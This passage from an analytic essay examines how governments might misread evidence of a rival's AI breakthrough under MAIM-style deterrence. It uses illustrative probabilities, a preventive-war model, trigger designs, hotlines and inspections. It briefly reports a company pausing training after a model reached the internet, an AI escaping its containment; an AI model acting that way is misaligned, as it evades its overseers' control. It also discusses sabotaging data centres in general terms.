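A D of 0.5 is probably too high, since the signal in the earlier examples supplies about 2.4 units a year, or 0.2 a month. A rival that hides its work lowers D further. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) applies Lorden's framework to this kind of opponent. If the rival could make its laboratories look the same before and after a breakthrough, D would be zero, and the analysts would learn nothing by watching for longer.

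The formulas also assume that each month's evidence is new. A factory that analysts have mistaken for a data centre will appear in the satellite images every month. If they added 0.5 for it each time, that single mistake would push the total past the one-per-decade level of 4.8 after ten months.

### Attacking now or in three months

The strongest reason to act early is that sabotage may stop working. If AI systems are designing their successors, the rival may soon have better cyber defences, copies of its models in many places and perhaps new weapons. The chance that a response succeeds, s, then falls with each month of waiting, so the threshold for acting, W/(sL), rises.

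Suppose an alarm has raised the probability of a breakthrough to 27%. The loss from a breakthrough, L, is ten times the cost of an attack, W, and an attack today would have an 80% chance of working. The government can attack now, or collect three more months of the bell-curve evidence and then decide. These numbers are illustrative, and the gains are averages compared with doing nothing.

| Choice | Gain if a mistaken attack costs W | Gain if a mistaken attack costs 2W |
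|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 1.1W | 0.4W |
| Wait, and the chance of success stays at 80% | 1.5W | 1.2W |
| Wait, and the chance of success falls to 40% | 0.5W | 0.4W |

If the chance of success holds steady, waiting is better in both columns. If it halves, attacking now is better, provided that a mistaken attack does no more harm than a justified one. In that column, attacking now becomes the better choice once the chance of success after three months drops below about 68%. But if a mistaken attack does twice as much harm, waiting is about as good as attacking even when the chance of success halves, so a government whose chance is falling fast may still have no good reason to hurry.

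In the first column, waiting also lowers the chance of mistakenly attacking an innocent rival. That chance is 73% for an attack now. After three months of further evidence, it is 27% if the odds of success have stayed the same and 15% if they have halved.

Wildeford and Delaney give reasons to think that attacking early would achieve less than this. Developers increasingly spread training over several sites, and a well-funded military project could put its chips underground, so s may be low from the start. If they are also right that a lead may not be decisive, L is smaller too. They add that governments regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, so an attacker would lose support abroad.

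These reasons to wait are weaker if automated research goes quickly, because a lead of a few months then matters more. Waiting does the least harm when progress is slow, which is also when the evidence is easiest to interpret.

### How ignorance can cause a war

Political scientists have studied a similar choice in work on preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modelled a state that can invest in its armed forces and a rival that can attack before the investment pays off. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the rival can't see it, the state may hope to build up in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even when the state has not invested. Debs and Monteiro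 apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

A mistaken war needs two conditions. The shift in power must be large enough that the watching state would attack if it were certain, so sL must exceed W. The other state must also be tempted to build in secret. Let d be the chance that the watcher catches a secret project, G the gain from completing it, C the harm from being attacked and k the project's cost. In a simplified version of the game, the temptation exists when

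(1 − d)G − dC > k

Suppose that G is 10, C is 5 and k is 1. The temptation disappears once d passes 60%. An intelligence service that would catch more than 60% of projects deters all of them, so its government has no reason to attack without evidence.

Now suppose that the service catches only 40% of projects, that L is ten times W and that attacks succeed half the time. If the watcher never attacked without evidence, the other state would always build, and if it always attacked, the other state would never build. Each state therefore has to act partly at random. The other state builds 29% of the time, and the watcher attacks 75% of the time when its analysts have found nothing. There is a 53% chance that the other state has no project and the watcher attacks it anyway.

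More effective attacks make this worse. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, the other state builds less often, but the watcher is just as likely to attack without evidence, so the chance of a mistaken attack rises to 62%. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that aren't arming. If a cyber command perfected its tools for disabling data centres while its country's analysts learned nothing new about what the data centres were doing, a mistaken attack could become more likely.

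The numbers are not a forecast for AI. American and Chinese companies are racing mainly for customers, and no minister decides each year whether to begin a breakthrough. *Peaceful Uncertainty* also suggests that models of this type predict too many wars. It finds that war is less likely when states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities than when they can foresee them. AI gives states a reason to hold back, because they don't know how much a breakthrough would be worth, and a reason to strike, because they may suspect that a rival has secretly begun one. The case for striking could quickly grow stronger if one country's AI won a dramatic military success and removed the doubt about what a breakthrough is worth.

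### The defence of MAIM

In their September 2025 reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models. But they blame the race itself for the danger and think MAIM would reduce it, because states would discuss their red lines, escalate in steps and build ways to check on each other.

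False alarms don't depend on MAIM. An analyst in Beijing could misread an American data centre without having heard of MAIM. But a plan approved in advance can reduce the chance of catching the mistake. Without a plan, leaders would meet to discuss how to respond, and someone may notice the error during those meetings. With one, they have already had much of that discussion, before there was any evidence to examine.

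Hendrycks and Khoja also think that an intelligence recursion lasting months to years would leave rivals plenty of time. That depends on how long it lasts. If it takes two years, a service with a D of 0.5 could accept one false alarm a century and still have about ten months left to act. If it takes six months, and the government needs three months to decide on and carry out the sabotage, the analysts have three months for detection. Their false alarms would then come every four to 15 months, depending on the approximation used. For recursions too fast to catch, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. An earlier line gives more time, but it is closer to companies' everyday work, so innocent laboratories would cross it more often.

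They deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. However, everyone can see an attack on a power grid, and no one commits one by accident. A company that lets AI run more and more of its research might cross a vague line without its own government noticing. The grid's survival is also weak evidence that vague red lines deter attacks, since rivals have other reasons not to attack it.

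In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim doesn't know who did it, and that a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. These claims are hard to reconcile. A laboratory whose training run fails mysteriously may blame a faulty cable or the wrong country. The victim has to know who was responsible to understand the warning, and then it also knows whom to retaliate against.

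The most dangerous part of the argument is its treatment of defences as evidence of hostile intent. If a rival dismissed demands for transparency and protected its AI projects against sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja write, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a threat of sabotage gives every laboratory a reason to protect itself, whether or not it is seeking dominance. Suppose that 95% of laboratories seeking dominance would strengthen their defences after such a threat, and that 80% of the others would too. Seeing the new defences would then raise a government's estimate that a laboratory was seeking dominance from 27% to only about 30%. A government that treated the defences as confirmation would be reacting largely to the effect of its own threat.

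Their case for transparency is much stronger, and the preventive-war model supports it. They describe deterrence as a route to inspections, because states will not build ways to verify one another without a strong reason. That may happen, but the same threats could also persuade a government to keep inspectors out, for fear that the inspectors would be choosing targets.

### Comparing triggers

The errors a state makes depend heavily on what its trigger requires. The table below uses the same 1,000 imaginary years as before, 20 of which contain a breakthrough. Each indicator appears in 90% of years with a breakthrough and 5% of years without one.

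| Evidence needed for an attack | Mistaken attacks | Breakthroughs missed |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 49 | 2 |
| Two indicators with independent errors | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| Two indicators that often share the same error | 24 or 25 | 4 |
| Any two of three independent indicators | 7 | Fewer than 1 |

A trigger based on a single indicator, such as a cluster above a certain size, works quickly and is easy to explain to the public and the rival. But it also produces by far the most mistaken attacks and is the easiest to fake or evade.

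Requiring two indicators before attacking removes nearly all the mistaken attacks if the indicators' errors are independent, but only half if a cloud service or a cautious legal department could cause both errors. Requiring any two of three leads to fewer mistaken attacks than relying on one indicator, and it also misses fewer breakthroughs, because a breakthrough that escapes one source usually shows up in the other two. This is the best argument for spending money on a third kind of source instead of a better version of the first. However, it would be hard to find three sources that go wrong for different reasons, since satellite images, electricity records and chip sales all respond to the same construction boom.

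A probability threshold, such as "act at 90%", can use all the evidence and give more weight to the stronger pieces. Its weakness is that the probability depends on a prior, which can change with the latest forecasts even when there is no new evidence about the rival. A prior is also harder for a minister to inspect than the second indicator. A government could reduce the influence of the prior by requiring both a high probability and a minimum amount of new evidence about the rival.

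These designs all lead to a single decision, whether to attack. A graded trigger instead matches each response to the strength of the evidence. One indicator might prompt the state to collect more intelligence, a second report might justify a direct question or a demand for an inspection, and only strong evidence from independent sources would permit force.

Steps that do little harm should have low thresholds. Suppose that demanding an inspection does a hundredth as much harm as an attack and has a 10% chance of preventing the loss, perhaps because the rival agrees to limits. With L at 10W, the threshold is 1% for the demand and 20% for an attack that works half the time. A state with a 2% prior should then ask for inspections before it has seen any signal, which is an argument for making them routine.

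In the 1,000 imaginary years, a state that questioned its rival after one indicator and attacked only after two independent ones would receive 49 false alarms. About 47 of them would lead only to questions, and the other two or so would lead to an attack. The state would attack in time in about 16 of the 20 real cases, and in two of the other four it would at least have questioned the rival.

The steps also improve the evidence. If questions and inspections raised D from 0.5 to 1, the delay at one false alarm per decade would fall from about ten months to five. This might make up for the time the steps take.

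But a direct question warns the rival. A laboratory with a real breakthrough could then copy its models to other sites or speed up its work. The approach worked at Kumchang-ri partly because the suspected reactor was years from completion. Steps can also build on one another, as the telephone conferences did in June 1980. A ladder of responses therefore needs rules for de-escalation. For example, each step could expire unless new evidence justifies renewing it.

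### Steps a state can take back

Whether a state can undo its response to an alarm matters because most alarms are false. The state can cancel extra satellite coverage or apologise for a suspicious question, although the question may have revealed what the state knew and how it knew it. A public demand for an inspection is harder to withdraw because leaders look weak if they do.

Restrictions on trade are only partly reversible, so a ban prompted by a false alarm could have effects that last decades longer than the alarm. A government can quickly allow chip sales again, but by then the buyer may have found another supplier. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy, as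 China tried to build its own industry.

Cyber operations vary in how easily they can be reversed. An attacker can remove hidden software that it has never used. Cutting a data centre's power for a week delays the work and may do little lasting damage, but it reveals how the attacker got in, so the attacker probably can't do it again. Wiping a model or corrupting its training data may be permanent. A missile strike causes deaths, which can't be reversed.

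A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The thief could also test the model to learn how good it was, and so whether the alarm was false. If it was, the rival would still have its data centre and its researchers. But the theft couldn't be undone, and if the model was dangerous, two governments would have to control it instead of one.

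Failing to act on a real breakthrough may also be irreversible, so a preference for reversible steps can't settle the matter alone. Petrov could wait because ground radars would soon confirm or refute the warning. An analyst of AI has no equivalent check, so a government that wanted to wait would need a plan for living with a rival's success: protected nuclear forces, stronger cyber defences and a fair chance of catching up. RAND's 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy recommends preparations of this general kind. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises it as advising the United States to keep its options open, improve its view of computing at home and abroad, and write emergency plans in advance. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that other states would be watching.

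### Hotlines and guardrails

In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line. Until then, Soviet diplomats in Washington had depended on a telegraph company's messenger to collect their urgent cables. Leaders later used the line during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Lawfare. It is harder to say whether the line prevented anything, and *call me maybe*, a short investigation written for charitable donors, found little empirical evidence that hotlines work.

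The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two months later nobody had announced who would staff the AI channel, what counted as an incident or what the other side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

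Even the name of the new channel between the US and China could cause a misunderstanding. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese government's version refers to "AI incidents". To the strategists behind MAIM, superintelligence is what a state should sabotage a rival to prevent. An American official who reported a "super intelligence incident" over the channel might mean that a chatbot had entered a government website.

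Such a line could help most with events like OpenAI's pause in September. If Washington had told Beijing within a day that the company had stopped training because a model had reached the internet, Chinese analysts would have had a specific explanation they could check, which is more useful than a bare denial.

How much a reply helps depends on the habits of the government giving it. Suppose an innocent state would answer a question promptly with facts that analysts could check 80% of the time, and a guilty state would do so 30% of the time. An answer would then lower a 27% suspicion to 12%, and silence would raise it to 56%. If the government rarely answers anyone, and the figures are instead 20% and 10%, silence raises the suspicion only to 29%, which tells analysts almost nothing. The situation between Washington and Beijing is similar, because China rarely uses its existing crisis links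 in a crisis, according to War on the Rocks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) sensibly argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they need the line in an emergency.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Trump announced that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

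Bessent described the most concrete result, telling CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If they keep to the agreement, neither will let a computer launch an attack as soon as some indicator crosses a threshold, which would rule out the automatic sabotage that Arnold imagined. An officer could still approve a prepared attack in a minute, on evidence that an AI system had assembled and the officer couldn't check. It is also unclear whether covert sabotage of a data centre is a "major military operation", and each government could decide that for itself in secret.

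### How inspections can raise alarms

Verification could do more than any hotline, because it would make innocent activity easier to distinguish from a secret breakthrough. At present an undeclared data centre is weak evidence of a breakthrough, since companies have many reasons for secrecy. Suppose analysts would find signs of an undeclared data centre in 40% of years with a secret breakthrough and 20% of years without one. A sighting would then raise the probability of a breakthrough from 2% to only about 4%. If both countries agreed to declare their large data centres, honest companies would comply, and the 20% might fall to 2%. A sighting would then raise the probability to 29%.

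Over 1,000 years, false alarms from this source would fall from 196 to about 20, compared with eight true alarms. Most alarms would still be false, and the false ones would be much more convincing than before, because a company that forgot to file a form would look like a state breaking its word.

Inspections would also produce false alarms. If inspectors visited 250 data centres a year, and honest mistakes in the records made the number of chips look wrong at 2% of them, they would report five discrepancies a year. A camera failure at a sensitive site would also raise suspicion, as would a company that refused to show inspectors its training code for fear of losing it to a competitor. An agreement therefore needs a routine procedure that allows time to explain and repair ordinary faults before anyone treats them as violations.

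The preventive-war game suggests that inspections need not be perfect. With the numbers used above, raising the detection rate for secret projects from 40% to a little over 60% removed both the temptation to build one and the reason to attack without evidence. Counting chips could plausibly raise detection that much for secret clusters, but not for new algorithms at declared sites.

Inspectors also learn where a building's power and cooling enter, which is what a saboteur most needs to know. If a state learned more from inspections about how to hit a data centre than about what happened inside, inspections would raise s without raising d, which in the same game makes attacks on innocent projects more likely. Negotiators could limit this by relying on sensors that report a few agreed quantities, such as the number of chips and the power they draw, or on inspectors from a third country who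 don't pass on floor plans. Either arrangement would have to be working before the first serious alarm, since a government that already suspected a breakthrough would have little time to negotiate it.
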